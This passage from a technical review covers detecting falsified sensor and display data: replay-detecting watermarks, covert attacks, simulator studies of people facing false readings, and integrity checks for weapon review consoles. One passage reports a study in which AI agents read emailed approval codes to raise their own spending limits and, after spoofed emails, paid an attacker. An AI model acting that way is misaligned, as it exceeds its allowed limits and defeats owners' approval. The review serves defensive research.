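The watermark also makes control worse, because it disturbs the tank whether or not anyone is attacking. The level's typical deviation from its target rises from 0.85 to 1.03 centimetres. Control engineers usually measure quality by a weighted sum of the average squared deviation and the average squared command, with lower values being better. With weights of 0.5 and 1, for which this controller is the best possible, the sum roughly doubles, from 0.48 to 0.98. The increase in this sum and the rise in the alarm's average are both proportional to the watermark's variance, so halving the variance halves both. Designers can only look for the most detection within a loss of control quality they accept. The survey by Liu and colleagues shows that, in a plant with several pumps, a single random signal sent to all the pumps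 in fixed proportions can achieve this optimum.

Many later papers try to reduce the control performance lost to watermarking. Some switch the watermark on only periodically, or only when the residuals look suspicious. *An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khazraei, Kebriaei and Salmasi, 2019) couples an additional signal to the plant so that the residual becomes unstable during a replay while the plant itself stays stable. The residual then grows as it would if the plant's *A* were unstable, though the signal still reduces performance somewhat. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) adds no signal and instead analyses the frequencies in the data, for plants whose commands and readings travel over noisy channels.

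Another approach marks the sensor readings instead of the commands. In *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks* (Ferrari and Teixeira, 2020), filters at the sensors alter each reading before it crosses the network. The receiver reverses the alteration, so the watermark does not degrade control. But the two ends must share a secret, and the watermark, like a digital signature, protects a reading only against tampering that happens after the sensor applies the mark.

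### How long detection takes

An alarm with a fixed window misses most replays if the window is short and is slow if the window is long. Sequential tests evaluate each reading as it arrives and stop once there is enough evidence. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) applies one such test, the cumulative sum test, to replay. The test keeps a running score that rises when a reading fits a replay better than normal operation and falls otherwise, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold.

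Naha and colleagues' test also makes better use of the watermark than the chi-square alarm, which measures only the size of the residuals. Their test also checks whether the residuals vary with the current random changes. In normal operation the filter has already accounted for those changes, so the residuals do not vary with them. During a replay they do, because the prediction includes the effect of the current changes and the recording does not.

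The speed of the test depends on a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average amount of evidence that one reading provides. It is zero when the false data have exactly the same distribution as genuine data. For very rare false alarms, the worst-case average delay approaches

delay = ln(average number of readings between false alarms) ÷ divergence.

In the tank example the divergence is about 0.14. With one reading each second and a tolerance of one false alarm a day, the detection delay is ln(86,400) ÷ 0.14, or about 81 seconds. A test that ignored the known watermark and used only the size of the residuals would take about 224 seconds. Allowing only one false alarm a month would increase the delay from 81 seconds to about 105, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

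A watermark with four times the variance cuts the detection delay from 81 seconds to about 17, but raises the control cost to 2.48, five times the original. A water utility could tolerate the longer delay because a tank takes far longer to overflow, but even 17 seconds would be too long for the supervisor of a weapon that engages missiles automatically.

Yaghooti and colleagues show that faster sampling has limits as a way to detect replayed data. As the interval between readings shrinks, each reading becomes noisier, and as the interval approaches zero, their chi-square alarm can't detect any replay. Part of this loss occurs because the alarm's window holds a fixed number of readings, so it covers less time as sampling speeds up. Intervals that are too long also weaken detection and harm control, so the best interval lies in between. They demonstrate the trade-off in a simulation of a hovering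 quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

Some processes also react late. If a pump command takes two seconds to affect the reading, comparing the residual with the latest random change reveals little. Naha and colleagues instead compare the residual with the change from two seconds earlier, which increases the divergence and shortens the detection delay.

Two papers from 2026 use the same divergence for other attacks on sensor data. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* treats an attack as stealthier the more closely its data statistically resemble normal data. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* compares the distribution of recent residuals with a reference from normal operation, because alarms on individual values miss an attacker who keeps every value within limits. For example, a hundred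 residuals that are each unremarkable but almost all positive would not trigger an alarm on individual values but would fail this comparison. A perfect replay without a watermark would still pass both methods, because its data do not differ statistically from normal data.

### Attackers who know more

Theorists often study replay attacks, partly because the attacker does not need to understand the plant. A physical watermark defeats this attacker. Liu and colleagues report in their survey, citing Rubio-Hernán and others, that the original watermark schemes fail against "cyber-physical adversaries", who have access to the network and know the process.

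Suppose an attacker adds 1 centimetre to the tank's level every second and knows exactly how this changes the readings. The attacker takes the live readings and subtracts 1 centimetre from the first, 2 from the second and so on. The result is exactly what the sensor would have reported without the attack, including the tank's response to the current watermark. The residuals are therefore those of normal operation, and no test of these data can detect the attack, however long it runs. Researchers call this a covert attack.

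Errors in the attacker's knowledge affect the data, but the effect can be small. If the attacker subtracts only 0.95 centimetres for each centimetre added, the readings drift upwards by 0.05 centimetres a second. The filter follows most of this drift, so the residual's average shifts by only about 0.08. Even a sequential test designed for this error, and set to allow one false alarm a day, would need about 3,300 readings to detect it. That would take nearly an hour, and the tank would have overflowed long before then.

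Some attacks need no false readings. If two tanks share one sensor that reports their combined volume, an attacker can pump water from one to the other without changing the reading. No analysis of the existing data would reveal the transfer, but a second sensor on either tank would.

The watermark must also be secret. An attacker who understands the plant and knows both the old random changes and the new ones can alter the recording to show the right response. The commands passed through the controller where Stuxnet's code sat, so similar code could read any watermark in them, although it would still need a model of the centrifuges to forge the response. The computer that generates the watermark and runs the test must be out of the attacker's reach too, and the engineering computers at Natanz were not.

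Defenders can make an attacker's model of the plant go out of date by continually changing how the system behaves, an approach called moving target defence. A model of last week's plant then no longer predicts today's readings. *On Minimal Tests of Sensor Veracity for Dynamic Watermarking-Based Defense*, by Satchidanandan and Kumar, addresses plants in which only some of the sensors send false readings to the controller. A sensor that the attacker has missed provides an independent check, like the patrol that can see the truck.

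### Processes that change

The defender needs a good model too, because the prediction, the residual and the watermark test all depend on it, and a slightly wrong model produces residuals that look like an attack. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, note that the necessary measurements can be costly and that systems change unexpectedly, as a power grid does when its connections change. Their procedure learns the plant's behaviour while the plant runs and improves the watermark as it goes. They prove that it converges on the best design, assuming nobody attacks while it is learning. If an attacker is already supplying false data during that period, the procedure could learn to treat those data as normal.

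Most of the theory also assumes that the process is linear, meaning that doubling the command doubles the response, and that its rules stay the same over time. Real machines break both assumptions. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) shows that an alarm based on residuals alone can miss a replay in nonlinear plants as well. For such plants, engineers no longer have a simple formula for the alarm's average under attack.

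Chen and colleagues use bounds instead. One bound is the least effect that a difference in commands must have on the readings, which measures how visible the watermark is. The other is the greatest effect, which limits the damage to control. They then design the watermark, controller and filter together to balance visibility against control better than they could by adding a watermark to a finished design. The method works only if the readings respond directly to the commands. If the response comes only through the plant's later behaviour, the lower bound is zero, and engineers have to define an additional output. The analysis also assumes a network without delays or noise, which is rarely true of the radio links between a weapon and its reviewer.

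When a plant's rules change over time, the watermark can change too. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) includes watermark-based replay detection in a general framework and argues that the framework extends to linear systems that vary with time. *DynaMark* (2025), which concerns the controllers of industrial machine tools, uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to adjust the watermark's strength from moment to moment, based on how the machine is running and the detector's confidence that an attack is under way. This limits the full loss of control quality to times when there is some reason to suspect an attack.

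### Watermarks for camera images

A weapon's reviewer often looks at video rather than a single number such as a tank level. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to camera images. Its test case is a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replaces the live camera images with recorded ones, so the robot acts on an old scene and may hit the person.

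Nobody can write down an equation for how every pixel will change, so the researchers train two networks. One compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The other predicts how this list will change, given the command the robot received, including its watermark. The difference between the predicted and observed lists is the residual, and a cumulative sum test adds up the evidence over time. In their analysis, the old watermark and the current one both widen the spread of the residuals during a replay, as in the tank. This result is approximate and applies to recordings from a situation much like the present one.

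The detector issues a result only at the end of each block of images, and the system switches to its emergency response only after several suspicious results in a row. These rules reduce false alarms but add to the delay. The emergency response ignores the camera and uses the robot's own sensors to bring the arm smoothly to a halt. The method assumes that the attacker cannot see the watermark and has not altered those sensors.

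Watermarking is harder to apply to human review than to the tank or the robot, because it needs something that responds to the defender's commands, and an enemy aircraft or a truck on a road does not. The defender does control the sensor, however. A drone could move its camera by small random amounts, and software could check that the image shifts to match. A plain recording would fail because it would show different camera movements. The added movement would make the picture less steady for the reviewer. An attacker with a recording of a wider scene could imitate the camera by moving a window around within it, but would have to know the random movements as they happened and respond without noticeable delay. A decoy would pass even a perfect check, because the camera's picture of it is live.

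## How people respond to false readings in experiments

Mathematical models of detection represent a reviewer as a fixed rule that turns each display into a decision, but people are less predictable. A growing number of experiments, most of them in flight simulators, have tested how people respond to false readings. The attacks usually deceived a sensor, for example with a false radio signal, and did not alter the display. The results are still relevant to falsified displays because the person sees a plausible but wrong reading in both cases.

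American researchers showed falsified indicators to licensed nuclear operators in a reactor simulator. They divided the operator's task into three steps. The operator has to recognise that some readings contradict others, work out which are correct, and respond to the plant's real condition. People often manage one step and fail at the next.

### Student pilots with false navigation data

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), Durieux, Taylor and colleagues had 30 student pilots make three simulated flights in a light aircraft. Software altered figures on the main flight display, while a map on a second screen and several backup instruments remained accurate. Nobody warned the pilots, but a questionnaire beforehand about their trust in satellite navigation and its risks may have put some on guard.

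On the first flight, false course, distance and time figures led towards the wrong airport. On the second, an approach in poor visibility, the display showed too high a speed and a heading towards the parallel runway. On the third, the displayed speed dropped to zero soon after take-off. Real aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure, not from satellites, so the false speeds resemble a falsified display more than satellite spoofing.

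Unlicensed pilots with a few hours' experience took 52.3 seconds on average to respond to the false data. Those with a private licence took 46.9 seconds, and those with a commercial licence or instructor rating took 42.0. The more experienced pilots also believed the false data or lost control of the aircraft less often (*p* = 0.005). But participants at every level first attributed the false data to a failed instrument or radio.

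The statistics for the response times are doubtful. Durieux and colleagues used an *F* test, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and reported a value of 221.9 against a critical value of 7.71. That critical value fits a comparison of two groups with six measurements in all, but the study had three groups totalling 30 pilots, for which the critical value is about 3.35. The *F* value of 221.9 is also hard to believe. Given the three averages, it would mean that pilots typically differed from their group's average by only about one second. Experienced pilots may well respond faster, but the test does not establish it.

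The truthful map made the deception easier to discover than a complete deception would have been, but the researchers also removed alarms and air traffic control, which made it harder to discover than on a real flight. They recorded signs of biased thinking, such as looking only for evidence that fitted a first guess, but a single analyst coded these as present or absent. Durieux and colleagues describe these observations as exploratory.

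### Noticing without a prompt

Nurses have an unusually direct way to check their instruments, because they can talk to the patient. In the simulation described in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment*, each nurse cared for three patients while an attacker took over one monitor after another. The monitors sounded alarms and showed critically low blood pressure, which the patients contradicted. By the end, 12 of the 20 nurses had realised that the monitors were wrong, and the other eight had not, despite having the same evidence.

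False readings can seem as accurate as real ones. *On Evaluating the Effectiveness of the HoneyBot* (2019) describes a test of a robot designed to mislead intruders. Forty people steered it through a maze by remote control. When 14 of them took a forbidden shortcut, the control panel switched without warning to values from a modest simulation based on recorded sensor behaviour. Ten of the 14 rated the accuracy of the readings at four or five out of five, and the group's average rating was 3.86, compared with 3.58 for all 40 participants. The comparison is rough, because the rating covered the whole session and the 14 had chosen to cheat.

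People respond more strongly to obvious failures. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, put 38 people in a simulated automated car and gave them another task to do. In one failure, the car's screens silently stopped showing turn signals. In another, a ransomware message appeared. Drivers took control more often after the ransomware message. Some may have noticed the missing signals and thought them harmless, so the experiment cannot distinguish drivers who overlooked the fault from those who tolerated it. Either way, an attacker who needs a weapon's supervisor to stay passive would want the failure to be silent.

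### Whether a warning helps

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) tested warnings directly. Pilots had to turn left shortly before reaching a radio beacon. A cockpit needle points to the beacon and swings round when the aircraft passes over it. For about half the pilots, the researchers made the needle swing several miles too early, so that these pilots would think they had flown past the turn. The pilots believed the experiment concerned cockpit design.

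Each pilot flew once without a warning and once with a warning from an air traffic controller that a cyber-attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems. Some pilots received this warning although nothing was wrong. The researchers counted how many pilots turned at the right place.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| False needle swing | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No attack | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

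Three more pilots under attack turned correctly with the warning than without it, but three fewer of the others did, so the total was 15 of 21 in both cases. Neither difference is statistically significant. Researchers would need about 42 pilots in each of two separate groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement from 40 to 70 percent correct.

Besides leading to wrong turns, false warnings increased pilots' workload, which they rated at 37 out of 100 after a false warning and 24 on a normal flight. Pilots also spent less of their viewing time on the basic flying instruments, 39 percent compared with 60 percent. They rated their workload at 49 in an attack without a warning and 42 in an attack with a correct one.

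The warning was deliberately vague, and the controller forbade further radio contact, so pilots could not ask which instrument to doubt. Several said afterwards that they wanted to know which parts of the aircraft the attack affected. Gontar and colleagues recommend alarms that name the suspect system and state how certain the threat is. Warning a weapon reviewer that "the console may be compromised" would have the same weakness, because it would give the reviewer reason to doubt every reading without a way to decide which to trust.

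The experiment closest to a falsified display comes from medicine. Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had used software to add lung tumours to some hospital scans and erase real ones from others. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99 percent of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94 percent of those with erased ones. When the radiologists were told about the tampering and shown more scans, they still accepted 60 percent of the added tumours and missed 87 percent of the erased ones.

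The radiologists had no second scan to compare, so after the warning they could only look harder at the same images. This helped somewhat with added tumours, which they could examine, but much less with erased ones. A weapon reviewer would have the same difficulty if an attacker deleted a civilian vehicle from the picture, even if the reviewer knew tampering was possible.

### Whether experience helps

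Thousands of flying hours did not reliably protect the pilots Gontar and colleagues tested from being misled by a false reading. By chance, the group that faced the false needle was much more experienced, averaging about 6,100 hours compared with 950 in the other group. Six of ten still turned at the wrong place when they had no warning. Experience in that group ranged from 270 to 23,000 hours, but the study was too small to compare the group's novices with its veterans.

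Experience teaches people how often things normally happen. In *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), 30 airline pilots flew a simulator through three attacks on cockpit safety systems. The pilots knew that the study was about cyber-attacks, but not which systems would be attacked or when. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) is an earlier account of the same work, so the two papers are not separate evidence.

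In one flight, the researchers made nonexistent aircraft appear to approach the pilot's own, which set off repeated alarms with instructions to avoid a collision. Most of the pilots recognised these as false. Some said they normally get at most one such instruction a year, so several in half an hour looked wrong. This knowledge, which a novice would lack, is little use against a replay of ordinary readings, because those occur as often as an experienced operator expects.

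The student pilots' results fit this pattern. Experience helped them notice that something was odd and keep control of the aircraft, and more experienced students were more likely to radio for help when unsure. But experience did not lead them to suspect an attack, which their ordinary training had given them little reason to consider.

Specific training may help even experienced operators. Eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers became better at identifying simulated attacks after a briefing and training videos. They also went through the simulation three times, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

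### Cross-checking against a true source

The student pilots had a true source beside the false one, and could have discovered the wrong course on the flight between airports by comparing the two screens. Yet on average they spent 71 percent of their viewing time on the group of instruments that included the false figures. Researchers timed this with a stopwatch while watching the pilots' eyes, so the figure is approximate. Pilots who looked at those instruments more tended to take longer to notice a problem, but the correlation was weak (0.19) and accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation.

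People also need an accurate source early enough to respond to a false reading. Smith and colleagues tested this with the glideslope, a radio beam that slants down to the runway and guides landing aircraft. They moved the beam about two kilometres along the runway, so that it led pilots along a path 107 metres too high. Lights beside the runway, which do not depend on the beam, show the correct angle by changing between red and white.

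Of the 30 pilots, 26 abandoned the first landing. The other four saw that they were too high, corrected their course by eye and landed. The independent check worked for every pilot, but late. Those who abandoned the landing did so at an average of 930 feet, 1.1 miles from touchdown, with little more than a minute left. Most had noticed nothing wrong until the lights came into view, and some said that in very low visibility they might not have found out until the last moments. A weapon reviewer who gets a patrol's report after launch has the same problem, unless the weapon can still be recalled.

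*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues at Duke University, describes an experiment in which 36 people each supervised several simulated drones. A map showed the position reported by each drone's navigation system, which an attacker could falsify. Operators could check this position at any time against the drone's camera, which always showed its true surroundings. If the map put a drone over a road junction and the camera showed a coastline, the position was false.

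During two 18-minute sessions, each participant received 15 notices that a drone might be under attack, of which eight were correct. Participants recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and 84 percent of the false alarms, which is far better than guessing. They did this after only a tutorial and a practice session, while also steering drones and counting road junctions for their main task. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between supervising three drones and six.

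The detailed results suggest how to design such a check. Elfar and colleagues analysed 641 checks. Participants compared road patterns in 59 percent of them and got 15 percent of these wrong, compared with 19 to 20 percent when they compared terrain or landmarks. People who spent longer on the checks tended to be less accurate, perhaps because difficult cases take longer. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, identified two main strategies that operators used and found no significant difference between them in correct detection. Elfar and colleagues later designed software that routes a drone over distinctive ground and tells the operator when to check.

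A notice prompted each check, so the experiment does not show whether operators would have noticed a diverted drone on their own. It also did not test false video, because the camera feed was always accurate. An attacker who could replay video as well would leave the operator comparing two false sources that agreed.

### The cost of distrust

Every check rejects some true data. The Duke participants wrongly concluded that a drone was under attack in 16 percent of false alarms, and this error matters more as real attacks become rarer. Suppose that only one notice in 100 is correct and that people keep the same error rates. For every 100 notices, they would have a 78 percent chance of flagging the one real attack and would also flag about 16 drones that were fine, so fewer than one in 20 of the flagged drones would be under attack. People who saw so few real attacks would probably begin to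 dismiss the notices, and they would then wrongly flag fewer drones but also miss more attacks.

Smith and colleagues studied how 30 pilots responded to repeated false alarms from a collision-warning system. The alarms came with instructions to climb or descend, which pilots must follow within seconds. While the system was fully on, all but one of the pilots obeyed them. On average they followed four or five before turning the system down. By the end of the flight, 26 had turned it down, including 11 who had switched it off. If a real aircraft had been on a collision course, those 26 would have received no instructions for avoiding it, and the 11 would have received no alert at all.

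Even when the pilots recognised a false reading, the rules and the possible consequences of being wrong required them to act on it. The crew of a defensive weapon could be in the same position if their screen showed an incoming missile they suspected was not there.

False ground-collision alarms had a similar effect. During the first landing attempt, 20 pilots climbed away in response to the alarm, while ten landed in spite of it. Twelve pilots eventually switched the system off. This was a reasonable choice in good weather, over flat ground that some of them knew, but the same habit could be fatal in mountains at night.

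Some pilots also stopped trusting readings that were true. The landing system has two beams, the glideslope and another that keeps the aircraft in line with the runway, and only the glideslope was false. After abandoning the first landing, eight pilots worked this out and went on using the second beam. Eleven gave up the whole system because they could not tell which part was at fault. They had other ways to land, so this did them little harm. A reviewer whose console combines radar, video and identification signals may not be able to ignore one and keep using the others, and might have to either trust them all or refuse every engagement.

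Gontar and colleagues found no measurable loss of trust after a single false warning. Pilots who faced the false needle without a warning, however, rated their trust at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for pilots on a normal flight. A missed attack therefore seems to damage trust more than one false warning does, though the damage from repeated false warnings would probably accumulate. Some pilots in the study by Smith and colleagues said that exercises with too many attacks may teach people to ignore systems that are nearly always right.

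### Over-reliance on automated advice

The opposite danger is accepting a machine's recommendations too readily, which Hawley and colleagues described among air defence crews. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied reliance on software that marks likely underwater mines in sonar images. Participants searched the images first unaided and then with the software. Designers usually set such software to mark anything doubtful, because missing a mine is worse than a false alarm.

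In a mine-detection experiment, researchers changed how often the software raised false alarms and told only one of two groups about the change. Participants who did not know the rate became more or less ready to report a mine when it changed. Those who knew it judged more consistently and trusted the software more. This is a good argument for showing a weapon reviewer how often the software is wrong. But the published error rate comes from tests on genuine data, so a reviewer who relied on it while someone was deliberately feeding the software misleading data would be too confident.

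Reliance also depends on what people know about the technology. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from software or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so trained crews might behave differently, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

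In both experiments the images were genuine and only the advice could be wrong, so a careful person could find the error by checking the image. If the display were falsified, the software would recommend the false target based on the same false data, and the reviewer would probably take the agreement between the display and the software as confirmation.

### What carries over to weapon review

The experiments differ from weapon review in ways that affect how far their results apply.

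| Experiment | People | What was false | What stayed true | Told about attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durieux and colleagues | 30 student pilots | Course, distance, time and speed on the main display | Map and backup instruments | No |
| Gontar and colleagues | 21 pilots | One beacon needle, for ten of them | Other beacons and instruments | On one of two test flights |
| Smith and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | Ground alarm, nearby aircraft, landing beam | Runway lights, air traffic control, other landing aids | Knew the subject, not the type or timing |
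| Elfar and colleagues | 36 people | A drone's position on the map | The drone's camera | Yes, by notices that were often wrong |
| Mirsky and colleagues | Three radiologists | Tumours in scans | No second source | Only in the second trial |

Many of the false readings in these experiments alerted people that something needed attention, because an alarm sounded, a needle swung or a speed fell to zero. A replay of normal readings gives no such signal. The erased tumours are the closest case to a replay, and people detected them least often. The detection rates from the cockpit experiments therefore probably overstate how often a supervisor would detect a replay.

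The pilots also had more time than some weapons operators would. The student pilots took about 47 seconds on average to respond, and the airline pilots discovered the false landing beam only in the last minutes of the approach. A reviewer watching a parked truck may have that long, but a supervisor with only seconds to halt an engagement could not do most of the cross-checking that succeeded in the simulators.

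Pilots in the study by Smith and colleagues could also abandon a landing and try again, and all 30 finished without a major incident. A reviewer who must approve each engagement can refuse and wait for better information, which is equally safe. The cockpit results are therefore more encouraging for weapons that hold fire without approval than for those that fire unless a person objects. A crew defending a ship against missiles, however, has no choice that safe.

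The participants were also unusually alert. Several experiments contained many attacks within an hour or two, and the airline pilots had volunteered for a study of cyber-attacks. Military reviewers may work for years without encountering an attack. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in an automated system in everyday use, adds that laboratory participants are usually novices with little time to learn the equipment, and that their incentives are only substitutes for real ones. Trained crews know their consoles much better, so they would notice some oddities that a novice would miss, but they might also have stopped looking for them.

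Low stakes can distort behaviour in either direction. Durieux and colleagues saw students do things in the simulator that would have been seriously hazardous in a real aircraft. Three of the airline pilots who landed despite the ground alarm said they would have climbed away in a real flight. Real danger seems to push people towards the choice they consider cautious, which is usually to climb for a pilot but may be to fire for a crew that believes a missile is coming.

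## How well integrity checks on displays have worked in trials

People in these experiments caught false readings most reliably when they had a true source to compare them with and a reason to look. Engineers use integrity checks to supply both automatically. Cryptographic checks pass or fail data based on where they came from and whether anyone has changed them since. Statistical checks compare readings with what a machine should be doing, so they miss some attacks and raise some false alarms. Nearly all published detection rates are for statistical checks, and they come from water, power and reactor data, not from weapon consoles.

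### Signing data at the sensor

A digital signature lets a receiver test who sent a message and whether it has changed. The sending device calculates a short number, called a hash, from the message and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiving computer recalculates the hash and tests the signature with a matching public key. The test fails if someone has changed even one digit of a reading on the way. *Challenges of Security and Trust of Mobile Devices as Digital Avionics Component* (2016), which discusses data transferred to and from aircraft, describes this assurance as covering storage and transit. The test almost never rejects a genuine message or accepts a forgery, so the protection depends mainly on where the signing happens and who holds the key.

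Stuxnet shows why the place where readings are signed is decisive. It replaced the pressure readings inside the main controller, before they went to the control room. If that controller had signed its messages, it would have signed the 21-second recording, and the control room's computers would have accepted the false readings as authentic. The signature check would have worked correctly, because the messages did come from that controller and nobody changed them afterwards.

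According to Langner, the pressure sensors at Natanz produced an analogue electrical signal, which cannot carry a signature. A separate pressure controller converted the signal into a number, and he suspects that the attackers changed the calibration used for the conversion. A signature added after that step would have authenticated a wrong pressure. The device that converts the signal therefore has to sign the reading, the attacker must not be able to change its calibration, and the signed reading has to reach the control room. Langner estimates that plant owners usually take about ten years to adopt new control technology, so sensors that sign their own data would spread slowly.

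A drone's camera could sign each frame, which would expose video substituted on the radio link. If other software turned the video into a symbol on a map, the camera's signature would not cover the symbol. That software could sign its output, but its signature would only prove which program had produced the symbol.

### Timestamps and one-time numbers

A signature on an old message stays valid, so an attacker who cannot forge one may still replay a signed recording. To prevent this, each signed message has to include something that changes, such as the time of measurement, a counter, or a random one-time number sent by the receiver. The receiver rejects a message if the time is too old, the counter has not advanced, or the latest random number is missing. Video recorded yesterday would fail the last check because it could not contain a number generated today.

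This protection also depends on which device adds the number, because an infected controller could put the current time on an old reading and sign both. The receiver must allow for delays on the link, since a strict limit would reject genuine frames when reception was poor.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, with a digital wallet that had a daily spending limit. Raising the limit required a one-time code that the wallet company emailed to the owner, but the agents could read the owner's email. The researchers asked ten AI models, in 20 runs each, to pay three invoices that together exceeded the limit. Nine models read the code and raised their own limit at least once. When the task was only to summarise the inbox, and an attacker had sent emails posing as the owner, five models raised the limit and paid the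 attacker.

Every code was fresh and correct, but none proved that a person had approved anything. A code sent to a weapon reviewer through a compromised console would not prove approval either.

A physical watermark serves a similar purpose to a one-time number, but it passes through the machine itself, so a live reading has to show its effect. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Renewable-rich Microgrids Using Dynamic Watermarking*, tested one on a small physical power grid at Texas A&M University that ran entirely on solar power, and reported that it detected attacks effectively. Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the method to a moving vehicle, but only in simulation. Their proof covers attacks that persist indefinitely, and they note that it does not guarantee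 detection of attacks of limited duration. That limit matters for weapons because an engagement may last only seconds.

### Verified start-up and remote attestation

Verified start-up checks the software on the display computer. A small program built into the hardware tests the first piece of software before running it. That software tests the next piece, and so on up to the program that draws the screen. If a test fails, the computer stops the start-up or raises an alarm.

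Remote attestation lets one computer check which software another has loaded. A protected chip in the computer being checked records the hash of each piece of software as it loads. The checking computer sends a one-time number, and the chip signs the number and the record with a key that never leaves the chip. The checking computer then compares the record with a list of approved software. This would expose a modified drawing program. It would also expose a cloned operator panel, a threat described in *Digital Twin in Industries* (2024), because the clone would lack the key.

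An attestation record usually describes the software as it was when it loaded, so it may not show a change made later in the computer's memory. An approved program with an undiscovered weakness will also pass. Nor does the record show whether the data are true. At Natanz, the control room's software could have been genuine while it displayed Stuxnet's recording. The checking computer must also be out of the attacker's reach, since Stuxnet gave engineers a clean copy of the controller's program when they checked it through an infected machine.

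### Protected paths from data to pixels

Genuine display software still depends on the operating system, where malicious software could cover or replace what the program draws. A protected path keeps the rest of the computer from interfering with data on its way to the screen. *IntegriScreen* (2020) describes two main approaches in earlier work. One uses a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and supervises it. The other uses a separate trusted device, which designers need if they assume the attacker controls the whole computer.

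In online banking, a customer enters a payment on an ordinary computer, and the bank sends the recipient and amount it received to a small separate device with its own screen. If malicious software has changed the recipient, the customer can see the change there and refuse the payment. *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* describes a similar confirmation on a single computer, in which the program takes exclusive control of the screen while the customer checks the details. This method depends on the integrity of Windows, so it does not protect against an attacker who controls the operating system.

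Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the separate device is necessary if the attacker fully controls the person's computer and every message passes through it, because nothing the person does on that computer can then reliably show the other end that a human approved an action. They also prove that even a trusted device must be able to show that it generated its own key, or the other end cannot tell its approval from a forgery. They conclude that common authenticator apps and hardware wallets do not meet these requirements.

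The Countersign prototype runs on ordinary phones. The user approves a request with a button, fingerprint or face scan, and the phone's protected hardware holds the key. The core of the program is short, about 800 lines on the server and 150 in each phone app, so the method looks practical. But the study did not cover whether people read and understand the requests or approve them automatically.

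On a weapon, such a device could show the reviewer the coordinates the weapon had received, which would reveal a console that displayed one target and sent the weapon another. If false information had entered the system earlier, the console and the device would agree, so comparing them would not reveal it.

### Separately wired instruments

A separately wired instrument has its own sensor, cable and display. A person or a program can check the main display by comparing it with the instrument's reading. An attacker who controls the main system then has to falsify the instrument as well or risk the two visibly disagreeing.

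Trials on a research reactor at Purdue University showed that unaltered signals can expose falsified data. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, falsified data to make the reactor appear to shut down while it remained at high power. In the most thorough version, they changed five signals: the neutron count, its rate of change and the positions of the three control rods, which slow the reaction when they enter the core. They did not change the signals that indicate whether each rod is moving. One rule flagged any rod whose position changed while its movement signal indicated that it was still. This rule confirmed 94 percent of the moments that the researchers' software had already identified as suspicious, compared with 0.5 percent of the suspicious moments from normal operation.

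The movement signals came through the reactor's ordinary data network, so they were independent only because the researchers had chosen not to falsify them. A real attacker might falsify them too, though separate wiring would make this harder.

*Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), a survey, describes software that compares a drone's reported coordinates with its camera picture. A mismatch may mean a false navigation signal or replayed video. Another method uses the drone's position and the time of day to calculate where shadows should fall. It would expose morning footage shown in the afternoon, but probably not footage from the same hour the day before.

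### Monitoring before the controller

Engineers can also connect a monitor to the line between the sensors and the controller. It records each reading before the controller receives it, then compares that reading with the figure that reaches the control room. During Stuxnet's pressure attack, such a monitor would have recorded rising pressure while the control room received normal values. If the monitor used its own calibration, changing the pressure controller's settings would not have affected its readings.

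The Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) test bed in Singapore would be a suitable place to try this. It is a small working plant that purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes its two networks, one connecting the sensors to the controllers and the other connecting the controllers to one another. An attacker who had taken over only a controller would not be able to reach a monitor on the sensor network.

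Published studies of SWaT mostly use data other than readings taken before the controller. According to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), the physical measurements come from the controllers and the monitoring software, so an attack like Stuxnet's would falsify the detector's own input. The data sets also include network traffic, which researchers need because some attacks affect only the traffic and others only the measurements. The Purdue monitor had the same weakness, since Dahm and colleagues gave it the same data as the reactor's operators. These trials therefore cannot show how well a monitor placed before the controller would work. It should do better against a compromised controller, because its readings would differ from the controller's.

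### Comparison with a physical model

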